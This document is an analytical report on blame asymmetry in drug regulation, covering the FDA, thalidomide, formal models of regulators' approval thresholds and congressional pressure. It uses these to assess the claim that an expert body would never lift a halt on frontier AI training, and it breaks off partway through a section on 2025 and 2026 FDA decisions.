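# Blame asymmetry in expert regulators and the lifting of a halt on frontier AI training

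## The argument and its origin in drug regulation

Blame asymmetry means that people blame an official more for harm that follows an approval than for equal harm that follows a refusal or a delay. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, have argued for decades that blame asymmetry makes the agency approve too few drugs, and too late. The same reasoning leads to a stronger claim about artificial intelligence (AI), that if governments halted the training of the most powerful AI systems and left a panel of experts to decide when to resume it, the experts would never do so.

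In this report, a halt means a binding stop on training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Training is the long computation in which a system learns from data, and frontier training is the training of the most capable systems of the day. A resumption body is the expert body that would have authority to decide when a halt ends. Such a body is hypothetical, so any forecast of its behaviour has to draw on evidence from existing regulators. The argument about blame developed around one of these, the FDA.

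### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first studies it in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the usual sequence of human trials in *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay written around 1990. In the first phase, researchers test for toxicity and side effects, generally in fewer than a hundred healthy subjects. In the second, they compare several hundred treated and untreated subjects to test whether the drug works. The third phase runs for years with hundreds or thousands of people to settle matters such as dosage. The company then submits the results in a new drug application. Until the FDA approves it, hardly anybody outside a trial can get the drug.

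Much of this procedure goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and reached more than 40 countries before its link to severe birth defects became apparent. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received the application in 1960 and withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. After news of the birth defects broke in 1961, the drug was withdrawn worldwide, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

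The United States did not escape thalidomide entirely, because companies could then hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that more than 2.5 million tablets went to 1,200 American physicians, about 20,000 patients took them, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken domestically supplied thalidomide early in pregnancy. Their doctors had no legal duty to tell them that the drug was experimental.

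Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and the application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. After 1962 the company also had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, the FDA had to approve it explicitly, and the agency gained control over human trials. Critics point out that thalidomide was a safety problem, which the FDA had caught under the old law. The effectiveness rule would not have prevented the tragedy, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That seems right, but the criticism doesn't seem to apply to the law as a whole, because the amendments also tightened control of trials, which were how the drug had reached American women.

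The paperwork needed to satisfy the agency increased steeply. Seidman cites the manufacturer Parke-Davis, which submitted a 27-page report for a drug in 1938 and slightly more than 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can permit something that turns out harmful, which the FDA literature calls a Type I error and which will go by the name of approval error here. Or it can forbid or postpone something that would have done good: a Type II error, or delay error. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on the FDAReview website of the economists Alexander Tabarrok and Daniel Klein, arranges the possibilities roughly like this:

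| | The drug is beneficial | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The FDA allows it** | Correct decision | Approval error. Observers can identify the victims and trace the cause. The error tends to correct itself. |
| **The FDA does not allow it** | Delay error. Nobody can identify the victims, and few people acknowledge them even in the abstract. The error does not correct itself. | Correct decision |

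Tabarrok and Klein illustrate the two kinds of error with Tommy, a boy from Saginaw, Michigan. Suppose the side effects of a new drug make Tommy gravely ill. Television crews film him in his hospital bed, and when he dies they interview his parents. People blame the company, the officials who approved the drug and perhaps his doctor. Now suppose Tommy dies of a disease that a drug still awaiting approval would have cured. His parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug exists. If they hear of it and ask, the agency can answer that it must hold an unproved drug until it has resolved the safety questions, and nobody can contradict it.

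Tabarrok and Klein also put some weight on the table's point about self-correction, which is a separate argument. A bad drug on the market produces sick patients, complaints, lawsuits and a medical review, which tend to end its use. A good drug that is missing from the market produces none of these, even after years. Tabarrok and Klein conclude that people who design approval rules should watch especially closely for delay errors. This argument works only where somebody can undo the approval, as the FDA can by taking a drug off the market. They also hold that an agency can make too few approval errors. If faster approval caused hundreds of extra deaths and prevented thousands, patients as a group would be better off, although the dead could be identified and most of the people saved would never know they had been.

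Seidman had described the same imbalance in 1977, though he located it in Congress rather than in the agency. Victims of a drug accident can appear in photographs and their families can testify, while the victims of delay are hard to find and their injuries are hard to connect to any particular decision. He compared this with mining, where a society will spend almost without limit to rescue one trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer. The comparison is awkward for the critics, because in mining the preference for visible victims leads to too little protection rather than too much. That preference makes a regulator overcautious only where the visible victims are the ones harmed by what it permits.

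### Testimony from inside the agency

The most quoted evidence comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976. In all the agency's history, he said, "we are unable to find one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure" to approve a new drug. He added that hearings to criticise an approval had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Seidman takes the remark from the record of two days of Senate hearings in September 1974, published as the U.S. Senate's *Regulation of new drug R. & D.* (1975). *Deadly Overcaution* quotes a longer version second-hand, with slightly different wording, in which Schmidt says the lesson for his staff was that they could expect an investigation if they approved a controversial drug, but no inquiry if they disapproved it.

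Schmidt had an interest in making this argument. A month before those hearings, the same senators had heard eleven present and former FDA employees, and the record of that session, the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), shows that Schmidt had a difficult time. Senator Edward Kennedy told him that the eleven had complained of superiors who questioned their judgment only when they recommended against a drug. In an oral history recorded for the FDA in 1985, Schmidt still called the session an ambush. He therefore had strong reason to want Congress to think about the opposite failure.

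His claim is also narrower than it sounds. Kennedy had opened the August hearings with a list of complaints to examine, including that the agency's "go slow policies" kept treatments from Americans. Seidman mentions in a note that congressional interest probably helped one drug, L-dopa, onto the market. Even so, the head of the agency was describing a mostly one-sided pattern that his own staff could see.

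Testimony from J. Richard Crout, Schmidt's director of drugs, may be better evidence because he was arguing the other side, defending the agency against the suspicion that it approved drugs too easily. He told the senators it was "completely stupid" to think that officials whose names the public knew would "want to have another thalidomide weighing on our consciences". That fits the critics' account of what drug officials fear. But Crout spoke of conscience as well as of having his name attached to a disaster, and the two fears would need different remedies. Protection from congressional hearings would do little for an official who dreads having caused the deaths.

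Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, told the best-known story of the bias at work, which Tabarrok and Klein quote from his 2000 book. In the early 1980s Miller led the team reviewing recombinant human insulin, which is made by genetically engineered microbes. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application arrived, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data gave compelling evidence of safety and effectiveness, but refused to sign. "If anything goes wrong," he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

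The story illustrates the motive clearly because the supervisor had no scientific doubts that could explain the reluctance. But it is one man's recollection, published long afterwards by a committed critic of the agency. The FDA approved human insulin in October 1982, so any delay the supervisor caused did not last years.

Miller has made the general point many times. In *Drug Kingpin* (2010), his review of a history of the agency for Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that a wrong approval can be "a career killer" for the people involved, whereas wrongly keeping a product from patients is "usually a nonevent". His standard example of a wrong approval is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but left a small number of people with temporary paralysis.

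### The "invisible graveyard"

Critics now call the people who died because they could not get an unapproved treatment the invisible graveyard, but the idea is much older than the name. Seidman quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who told a congressional committee in the 1960s that keeping a valuable drug in trials could lead to more deaths than exact knowledge of its side effects would prevent. *Deadly Overcaution* described the victims of delay as "invisible" from the standpoint of media and politics. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgments on the FDAReview site, includes Walter Williams's 1996 comment on medical devices that when officials err towards caution "their victims are invisible", and Sam Peltzman's 2005 reference to "counterfactual deaths".

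The full phrase was in print by August 2015, when the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* described the bodies as "buried in an invisible graveyard". It may well be older. In a December 2018 column for The Daily Signal, Williams explained it as an established term.

The same collection lists 35 economists who favour loosening the FDA's control over new products and only three passages that point the other way. The compilers were themselves campaigning for looser control, and many of the 35 complain of cost or lost innovation without mentioning blame. Milton Friedman did attribute the problem to incentives. He compared the agency's behaviour to a cat's meow, which follows from how the animal is made, and on that view better officials would not help.

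### The argument in six steps

Put in order, and extended to AI, the argument runs:

1. Approval errors are visible, and people can trace them to the official who gave permission.
2. Delay errors are neither visible nor traceable.
3. Officials respond to blame.
4. So officials set their bar too high, the bar being how probable it must be that permission is safe before they grant it.
5. A resumption body would face the same incentives.
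6. So it would never lift a halt.

Premises 1 and 2 are generalisations with known exceptions. Schmidt described an approval error that stayed hidden for a generation. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors widely gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and a researcher did not show until 1971 that it had raised the rate of vaginal cancer in their daughters. Tabarrok and Klein concede that AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal, made officials answer for withholding drugs. These cases do not overturn the generalisations, but they suggest that a harm's visibility depends on how quickly it shows and on who can complain.

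Premises 1 to 3 do not by themselves support premise 4's claim that the bar is too high. If officials fear one kind of blame more than the other, they will set a higher bar than they otherwise would, which a simple model of the decision can make exact. Whether that bar is too high depends on where it should be, and for drugs that means estimating both the deaths a higher bar prevents and the deaths it causes through delay. The FDA's defenders have always accepted that testing takes time, but they argue that the protection is worth it.

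Premise 5 is an analogy, and Seidman's miners show where it could fail. A resumption body would lean towards refusal if the harm from restarting would be visible and the harm from waiting would not. That is plausible, but evidence from drug regulation cannot establish it, because it is a claim about AI and about who would complain during a halt.

The largest gap in the argument is between "too high" in step 4 and "never" in step 6. A bar that is too high delays permission only until the evidence reaches it. An official who should accept a 95 per cent probability of safety but holds out for 99 will still give approval once the evidence reaches 99. The FDA, which the argument treats as the model of the bias, regularly approves new drugs. Crout told the Senate in 1974 that most new drug applications eventually won approval. Even *Deadly Overcaution*, which is highly critical of the FDA, counts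 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, and its complaint is that they came years late.

The FDA came closest to "never" with heart drugs. Seidman reports that it approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Schmidt, a cardiologist, confirmed in his oral history that the division had gone year after year without approving anything. Staff members attributed this to one official who had the power to block approvals, distrusted anything the companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. Neither reason involves fear of blame. The stoppage ended because the official's superiors became convinced that patients were missing useful drugs and reorganised the division, over loud objections in Congress. Getting from step 4 to step 6 therefore requires showing that a resumption body would demand more evidence than it could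 ever receive, and that nobody with authority over it would be able or willing to intervene.

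## How blame raises the bar for approval

Whether fear of blame could make an official refuse forever, or only for longer than the public would want, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the official must permit or refuse something that is either safe or harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe, *A* the loss to society from an approval error and *D* the loss from a delay error. Permission turns out wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. Refusal turns out wrong with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pD*. Society does better with permission when *pD* exceeds (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to

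*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Suppose an approval error does ten times as much damage as a delay error, with *A* = 100 and *D* = 10. The bar is then 100/110, or about 0.909. Even an official with no career to protect would refuse at a 90 per cent probability of safety, so a refusal that looks timid isn't by itself a sign of bias.

Now suppose the official minds only blame, and that blame comes to a share *a* of the loss from an approval error and a share *d* of the loss from a delay error. Putting *aA* and *dD* in place of *A* and *D* gives the official's own bar:

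*p* > *aA* / (*aA* + *dD*)

Take *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, so that the official feels most of a visible disaster and hardly any of an invisible one. The bar rises to 90/90.5, or 0.9945. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

Expressed as odds, the rule is that society should permit training when the odds of safety are better than *A* to *D*, here 10 to 1. The official multiplies that threshold by *a*/*d*, which is 18, and so requires odds of 180 to 1. Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so halving the official's blame for both delay and approval errors would not change the bar.

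The bar reaches 1, meaning that the official would require certainty, only if *d* is exactly zero. Even at *d* = 0.001 it is about 0.9999. If the official also gives some weight to the real losses, and weighs both kinds of error equally, the bar always stays below 1. In the example, a weight of 0.2 for both lowers the required odds from 180:1 to 44:1, a bar of 0.978. With the same weight and *d* at zero, the required odds are 55:1. The weight must apply to both kinds of error, because concern about approval errors alone, like Crout's worry about having another thalidomide on his conscience, raises the bar just as blame does.

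A bar of 0.9945 may also take less evidence to reach than it seems. Suppose *p* starts at one half, and that a safe product passes every test while a harmful one passes each test half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds of safety. Four passes bring the odds to 16 to 1, which is enough for society. Eight bring them to 256 to 1, which is enough for the official with *d* = 0.05, and the official with *d* = 0.001 would approve after fourteen. If each test takes a year, the extra years of delay may lead to many deaths, but the delay is finite.

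### Waiting for more evidence

The formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator who refuses today can usually approve next year. In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) models an agency that can delay its decision. The agency estimates a new drug's danger, meaning the rate at which it would harm patients, from noisy test results. It starts with a rough guess, corrects it as results accumulate and grows steadily more certain. At any moment it can approve the drug or wait for more results.

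Approval earns the agency a political payoff, *B*, from the people who want the drug, and then costs it reputation at a rate equal to the drug's danger. If the agency discounts the future at a rate δ and knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug whose danger was below δ*B*. While it is unsure it is stricter, and approves only when its estimate of the danger falls to

δ*B* − (*S*² / 2σ²) × *F*″

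*S* is the agency's remaining uncertainty about the danger, σ is the noise in the test results, and *F*″ measures how much the agency gains from being able to react to news. The subtracted term reflects the value of waiting for more evidence before making a hard-to-reverse choice. This term shrinks towards zero as the uncertainty does. So the agency stops its review only once the payoff from approval exceeds both the reputation it expects to lose and the value of waiting. Very quick approvals are rare in Carpenter's model, even though the agency does not dislike uncertainty itself.

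All of this depends on approval being hard to take back. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but Carpenter argues that a recall does not restore the agency's reputation, because observers conclude that the original decision was bad. Carpenter (2006) added a practical reason in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*. Companies do what the FDA asks while they await approval, but comply much less afterwards. By September 2004 they had committed to 1,191 follow-up studies of approved drugs and had not started 68 per cent of them. The FDA could not fine them at the time, and suspending approval would have harmed patients too. Legal authority over a drug on sale also stayed with the office that had approved it, which had the least reason to reopen the question.

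Tabarrok and Klein argued that mistaken approvals tend to correct themselves, and they counted this in favour of approval. That seems right for patients, but the official who gave the approval takes the blame when the mistake is corrected.

Carpenter notes that such an agency could protect its reputation by reviewing applications forever, or by rejecting them all, if nobody objected. In his model, the objections come mostly from organised patients. The payoff *B* grows with the number of people who have the disease and with a "political multiplier", the number of citizens per patient who will press the agency or the politicians who oversee it. A larger payoff shortens the expected wait for any drug that the agency eventually approves. Carpenter gives the example of AIDS protesters, who swamped the FDA's headquarters while the drug ddI was under review, and the agency approved it quickly.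 When patients were angry about the price of another AIDS drug, AZT, they went to the New York Stock Exchange instead, because they blamed the manufacturer.

Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a tolerable drug stop lobbying for a better one. If a first drug cures 60 per cent of patients, an equally good second drug would cure only another 24 per cent (60 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent), so the agency has less than half as much reason to approve it quickly. Later drugs can therefore take longer to approve than the first, even when they are somewhat better. In the simple formula, *d* depends on who is waiting, what else they have and how well they can organise, so it can vary within a single agency.

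Any drug whose true danger is below δ*B* is eventually approved, but the expected wait grows without limit as the danger approaches that threshold. A drug above the threshold may never be approved, although the agency in the model cannot reject drugs and just keeps reviewing them. Carpenter compares this with the FDA's practice of calling a drug "not approvable" while letting the company submit more data.

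The line sits at δ*B*, and *B* measures political demand, not benefit to society. A drug that would do far more good than harm can therefore fall on the wrong side of the line if its patients are few or badly organised. More evidence won't help such a drug, because the agency would refuse it even with perfect knowledge.

### When applicants choose what to submit

The agency in Carpenter's model takes applications as they come, but real companies decide what to submit with the regulator's bar in mind. Carpenter and Ting's 2007 article, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, models this decision as a game. A firm has a product of uncertain quality and a private estimate of how good it is. It can pay for up to two experiments, whose results are public, and then it submits the product or gives up. The regulator, whose standard is higher than the firm's, approves or rejects the product without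 knowing the firm's estimate.

The bar deters firms from submitting some of their weakest products. But firms still submit products just below the standard alongside good ones, and the regulator often can't tell them apart. Approving them all would encourage more firms to submit weak products, and rejecting them all would keep out the good ones. So in some cases the regulator approves some and rejects others more or less at random, which means it wrongly approves some products and wrongly rejects others even though it reasons perfectly. A higher standard leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful rejections.

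Experiments are expensive for small firms, so when one submits early, the regulator suspects it of trying to avoid the cost of another test. The regulator therefore rejects more of these firms' products, including good ones. After long testing, the regulator is more suspicious of large firms, because a small firm that has kept paying for experiments has shown some confidence in its product, while a large firm with a good product would probably have submitted it sooner.

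Carpenter and Ting tested the model's predictions about approval errors on FDA decisions. They measured errors by serious safety revisions to a drug's label after approval, in 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, and by withdrawal from the market in at least one other highly developed country, in a later set of 1,071 drugs. Among large firms with long development times, errors fell as the firm's experience rose, as the model implies. The evidence for short development times was mixed, and the one significant estimate came from 18 drugs. They also found some evidence that approval errors became less common when review times fell after 1992, though they accept that other changes over those years, such as better detection of hazards, could explain this.

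They did not test the part about wrongful rejections. They wrote that it would be "almost impossible to know what drugs were wrongly rejected everywhere" because nobody would have the information. If researchers with a database of 32,216 molecules cannot find wrongful rejections, a newspaper or a congressional committee is unlikely to. This supports premise 2 of the argument fairly well.

Crout's statement that most applications eventually won approval is weak evidence of how high the bar was, because it leaves out the drugs that companies never submitted. Of the 16,723 drugs in the database with reliable records of development in humans, companies had submitted only 2,789, about one in six. They had abandoned the others or left their development unresolved. Many of those presumably didn't work, but some may have been good drugs whose makers expected the bar to be too high.

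### Choices whose errors stay hidden

In the simple formula, *a* and *d* are given. One explanation for them is that some choices are more likely than others to reveal whether the official was right. The economist Clare Leaver worked this out for regulators who set electricity prices in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007).

In Leaver's model, a regulator can be tough on a power company or generous to it. The right decision is to be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The regulator has only private, fallible evidence about those costs, and abler regulators get more accurate evidence. Regulators want to decide well, but they also want their peers or future employers to think them able. The company knows its true costs and protests in public ("squawks", in Leaver's term) if a tough decision was mistaken, but it keeps quiet about a generous one. Outsiders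 therefore learn whether a tough decision was right but not whether a generous one was.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are less able and right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also, at first, that all of them act on their evidence. Outsiders who see a tough decision succeed will put the chance that the regulator is able at 0.6, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it fails, they will put it at 0.2. A generous decision leaves their estimate at 0.5. When the evidence favours toughness, an able regulator can expect an average estimate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 from a tough decision and so prefers it to a generous one, while a less able regulator can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 and would rather be generous.

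Less able regulators who care enough about reputation will therefore sometimes, but not always, be generous against their own evidence. If they always were, outsiders would treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and the less able would want to make some tough decisions too. So they mix generous and tough decisions, and the more they care about reputation, the more often they are generous when their evidence points the other way.

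Leaver's regulators are too lenient to industry, while critics of the FDA complain of the opposite. The direction of the bias depends on which kind of mistake stays hidden. She shows that regulators would be too tough if the company exposed mistaken generosity instead, and that there would be no bias if outsiders learned the truth about both choices or about neither. With new drugs, mistaken refusals are the ones that stay hidden. The model then implies that less able officials will refuse some drugs that their own evidence favours, that able officials will go on approving drugs, and that an approval will do more for an official's reputation than a refusal. It does not imply that every official will always refuse.

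Leaver tested the idea on the commissions that regulate electricity companies in American states. Commissioners with longer terms should care less about outsiders' opinions, relative to the satisfaction of doing the job well. She found that an additional year of term length raised the chance of a price review in a given year by about six percentage points on average. The effect was largest when operating costs were low and a review would tend to lower prices. Household prices were also slightly lower under longer terms. If companies had been buying influence, longer terms should have given them more time to do so and led to fewer such reviews. The version published in the American Economic Review (Leaver 2009) reaches the same conclusion. This is good evidence that regulators avoid exposed decisions, though it comes from price-setting, where the harm is a higher bill rather than a death.

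Elected politicians face a related pressure. Bill Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a model by Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts in which voters re-elect a politician who made a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove it right. When the truth is unlikely to come out, the popular choice is safer even if it is probably mistaken. A politician would therefore risk very little by refusing approval if the public supported the refusal and nobody could show it was wrong.

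Officials may decide badly even when the truth always comes out. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows how this can happen when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. An expert whose decisions will be judged by their consequences may choose the option most likely to be right instead of the one with the smallest expected loss. In the example with *A* = 100 and *D* = 10, approving a product that is 80 per cent likely to be safe is probably right, but it has an expected loss of 20, against 8 for refusal. An official whose critics merely counted mistakes would approve anything with a probability of safety above 0.5, so blame has to be proportional to harm for the official to apply the bar of 0.909 that society needs.

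### Telling blame from other causes of caution

Slow approval on its own is weak evidence of blame asymmetry, because at least three other things can cause it. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act, which an official could have without fearing blame. Another is capture, where the regulator serves the industry's interests. Capture usually suggests leniency, but established companies may also want a high bar that keeps competitors out. A third is the value of waiting, which would lead even an official acting purely in the public interest to delay. What should end the caution depends on which explanation is correct.

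| Cause of caution | Caution should fall when | Caution should persist when |
|---|---|---|
| Blame asymmetry | The people harmed by delay can see it and complain | Further testing has nothing left to show |
| Omission bias | Permission takes effect unless the official acts to stop it | Nobody will ever learn who made the decision |
| Capture by industry | Influential companies want the product approved | Patients want a product that those companies would rather keep out |
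| Value of waiting | No further evidence is coming, or approval becomes easy to reverse | Publicity changes but the evidence does not |

Miller's supervisor found the insulin data compelling and still refused to sign. There was little left to learn by then, so blame explains the refusal much better than the value of waiting does, though this is only one anecdote. The quick approval of AIDS drugs under pressure from protesters also fits blame asymmetry, but AIDS was killing people who had few alternatives, so *D* was large and an official who ignored the protests would also have had reason to hurry. A fair test would compare two equally common and equally deadly diseases, only one of which had an organised patient movement. If the drugs for that disease were approved faster on equally good evidence, neither omission bias nor the value of waiting could easily explain the difference.

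The 1962 law provides a rough test of omission bias because it required officials to approve a drug explicitly, where before they could let it through by not acting. Omission bias would make officials more cautious after the change, but so would blame, since an explicit approval makes it easier to identify who let the drug through. The law also tightened other rules at the same time, which makes the effect of omission bias harder to isolate.

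Capture is the hardest of the three to tell apart from other explanations. Large, established drug companies get faster approvals, and Carpenter shows that an agency with no favourites would produce the same pattern, because it knows more about firms that have applied often and so has less to find out about their next product. Up to a point, a familiar firm with a below-average safety record can get a quicker approval than an unknown one. Many scholars have instead taken the faster approvals as a sign that large companies control the regulator. Carpenter proposes checking whether the advantage of size shrinks once researchers allow for the number of earlier applications. If it does, familiarity is the better explanation. He would also check whether the head start of the first drugs for a disease depends on how well the patients are organised, as his model implies, or on how well the producers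 are.

### When a high bar becomes a permanent refusal

A high bar can become "never" if the official loses nothing by delaying. In the simple formula, this means that *d* = 0 and the official doesn't care about the outcome itself. In Carpenter's model, it means that *B* = 0, so the agency would approve only a drug that harmed nobody. Both assumptions are extreme, since they require that no patient, company, politician or private scruple ever affects the decision.

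A more likely route is a limit on what testing can show. In the earlier example, each pass doubled the odds of safety because every test had a chance of catching any danger. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of harmful products carry a danger that the tests cannot detect at all, just as a trial of ordinary length could not have detected the harm that diethylstilbestrol did to patients' daughters years later. Those products pass every time, so no matter how many tests a product passes, the odds that it is safe never exceed 50 to 1, and *p* never rises above about 0.98. Testing can still meet society's bar of 0.909, but no number of tests of the same kind can meet the blame-averse official's bar of 0.9945. Meeting the official's bar would take a new kind of test or a change in what the official has to fear.

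Whether blame delays approval or prevents it can depend less on the strength of the blame than on how much certainty the available evidence allows. If the tests are good enough, even an official who weighs blame for wrongly approving far more heavily than blame for wrongly refusing will approve after a few more of them. But a moderate bias is enough to make the refusal permanent when the tests cannot detect some dangers.

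Firms may also stop producing evidence. In Carpenter and Ting's game, a firm with a weaker product may give up after one failed experiment if continuing is expensive. They point out that if firms could run more experiments than the game allows, some might abandon a product that would have proved good enough. The regulator would then never see the results that could have justified approval, even though it had not rejected the product.

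## Who gets blamed when a regulator says no

The last section used invented figures for blame, 0.9 for a bad approval and 0.05 for a bad refusal. Whether real officials face such uneven blame depends partly on how people judge harm and partly on what critics have attacked regulators for.

The best-known psychological evidence comes from experiments Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990. They asked people to imagine a vaccine that would protect a child from a deadly disease but might itself kill the child. Many people refused the vaccine even when it was less dangerous than the disease. This is called omission bias. If voters and politicians share it, they will be angrier about deaths a drug causes than about deaths it would have prevented. The participants knew both risks, so the bias did not depend on one group of victims being hidden. Publicizing the deaths that result from delaying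 or rejecting drugs might therefore reduce the asymmetry in blame without removing it.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about regulators, because participants made choices themselves rather than blaming others for theirs. A regulator's refusal also isn't always an omission. An agency that takes away something people already use is acting, so omission bias should protect it much less from blame.

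One example is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that a Canadian study in early 1977 found to produce tumours in male rats at the highest dose. The law required the FDA to remove carcinogenic additives, so the agency moved to ban saccharin, and Congress passed legislation to stop it. Richard Merrill, the agency's chief lawyer at the time, described this in an interview for the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2004). No other artificial sweetener was then on sale, so the makers and buyers of diet food could see what they would lose. Merrill also said that when an earlier study raised suspicions, the FDA was happy to have another one done because it could put off declaring saccharin a carcinogen. Officials welcomed this delay because they didn't want to ban a product, whereas critics say officials ask for more evidence because they fear approving one.

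### What Congress wanted to hear

The record of the 1960s and 1970s mostly supports the critics on new drugs, which have no users outside trials. Schmidt said hearings on approvals were too frequent to count, which fits what Seidman heard on Capitol Hill. Hearings offset the drug companies' influence and got members of Congress into the newspapers. One staff member told Seidman there was "no sense in having hearings unless you are going to get coverage", and injured patients made for better coverage than unavailable drugs.

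A year and a half before Schmidt testified, a Senate subcommittee did spend five days on the opposite complaint, which its staff wanted to refute. Sam Peltzman had calculated that the 1962 law cost consumers more than it saved them. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, and that his argument depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that in that case "you have no case at all". The FDA's director of drugs, Henry Simmons, testified that he knew of no such drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly circular, since the FDA considered a drug known to be safe and effective only when it thought the evidence good enough for approval.

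The agency changed its position once someone could name the missing drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States one by one, and in September 1974 Crout conceded to the Senate that some of those missing from the United States offered modest gains. Errors of delay can therefore be traced, but in this case it took a specialist and a second country for comparison. Even then, Seidman found little sign that Wardell's work had influenced anyone in Congress.

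Inside the agency, reviewers could instead be blamed for refusing a drug. The eleven present and former employees who testified to Kennedy in August 1974 included reviewers who complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe. If they were right, reviewers put their careers at risk by refusing drugs.

The FDA investigated itself and produced a 900-page report clearing its management. An outside panel called that investigation inadequate, although the panel's first chairman had resigned because, according to Merrill, he felt under pressure to confirm the charges. A further report, in April 1977, found that senior officials had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to neutralise reviewers who treated the industry as an adversary. It also found that drug companies were not running the agency, and that the senior officials, who were Nixon administration appointees,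 had themselves concluded that approval should be easier.

So reviewers answered to superiors who wanted more approvals, and those superiors answered to a Congress that attacked them for granting approvals. Premise 3, that officials respond to blame, leads to caution only if the person deciding hears mostly from people who object to approvals. Party politics also mattered. Schmidt was a Republican appointee facing a Democratic Congress, and Merrill thought members had less reason to embarrass the agency after a Democrat won the presidency in 1976.

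### Four years without a new heart drug

The staff attributed the gap in heart drug approvals between 1968 and 1972 to one official's scepticism rather than to fear. One staff member told Seidman that the official's doubts were "sound attitudes" taken to extremes.

Blame asymmetry may still help explain why the gap lasted so long. Wardell's surveys found that American doctors were mostly unaware of the drugs their British colleagues were using, so their patients are unlikely to have known what to complain about. The people who ended the gap, however, were criticized. Management began removing bottlenecks in 1970. In 1972 associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader denounced the transfer of two heart specialists as a serious threat to Americans' health, and in 1974 a House subcommittee attacked the procedures behind the approvals that followed.

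The managers had gone ahead even though anyone who had watched Congress over the previous decade could have predicted the reaction. This counts against a strong version of premise 3, because it shows that officials who expect to be attacked for approving drugs will sometimes approve them if they are convinced that patients are going without a useful treatment.

### Patients who knew what they were missing

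AIDS patients in the 1980s were much better informed than the heart patients had been. A former FDA employee, reviewing Carpenter's history of the agency for the magazine Asterisk, writes that people with cancer and AIDS demanded faster access to drugs and attacked the agency's morality. Carpenter judges that these attacks changed the FDA's behaviour far more than criticism of the drug lag had. The agency let patients with no alternatives take experimental drugs. It also began to approve some drugs based on fewer trials or on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as longer life.

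According to many histories, the activists forced these changes on the FDA, while Carpenter thinks the agency adapted skilfully to protect its standing. On either account, officials were responding to blame for delay. This supports premise 3 but undermines the conclusion critics draw from it, because officials who respond to blame will also speed up when enough people blame them for being slow.

The pressure can also go too far. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug review centre, overruled her staff and approved eteplirsen (sold as Exondys) for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, despite limited evidence that it helped. The Asterisk review cites this approval to illustrate why critics object to the agency's relationship with patient advocates.

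The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, in 2021. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA*, by Daniel Aaron and Avery Emery, lists it among drugs that won early approval on weaker evidence and turned out to harm many patients. Aaron and Emery attribute the looser standards to the power of drug companies, and add that people who challenge the companies risk being portrayed as anti-patient. Pressure from companies is hard to separate from pressure from patients because, as the Asterisk review notes, patient groups have grown more professional with the help of industry money. A company always knows when a refusal has hurt it, and it can pay for a campaign that features patients.

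### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, an academic known for complaining that the FDA approved too much, took charge of its regulation of vaccines and gene therapies. That summer a second teenager died of liver complications after receiving Sarepta's therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Jewett (2026), in *Divisive F.D.A. Vaccine Regulator Is Resigning*, reports that Prasad demanded Sarepta stop distributing it.

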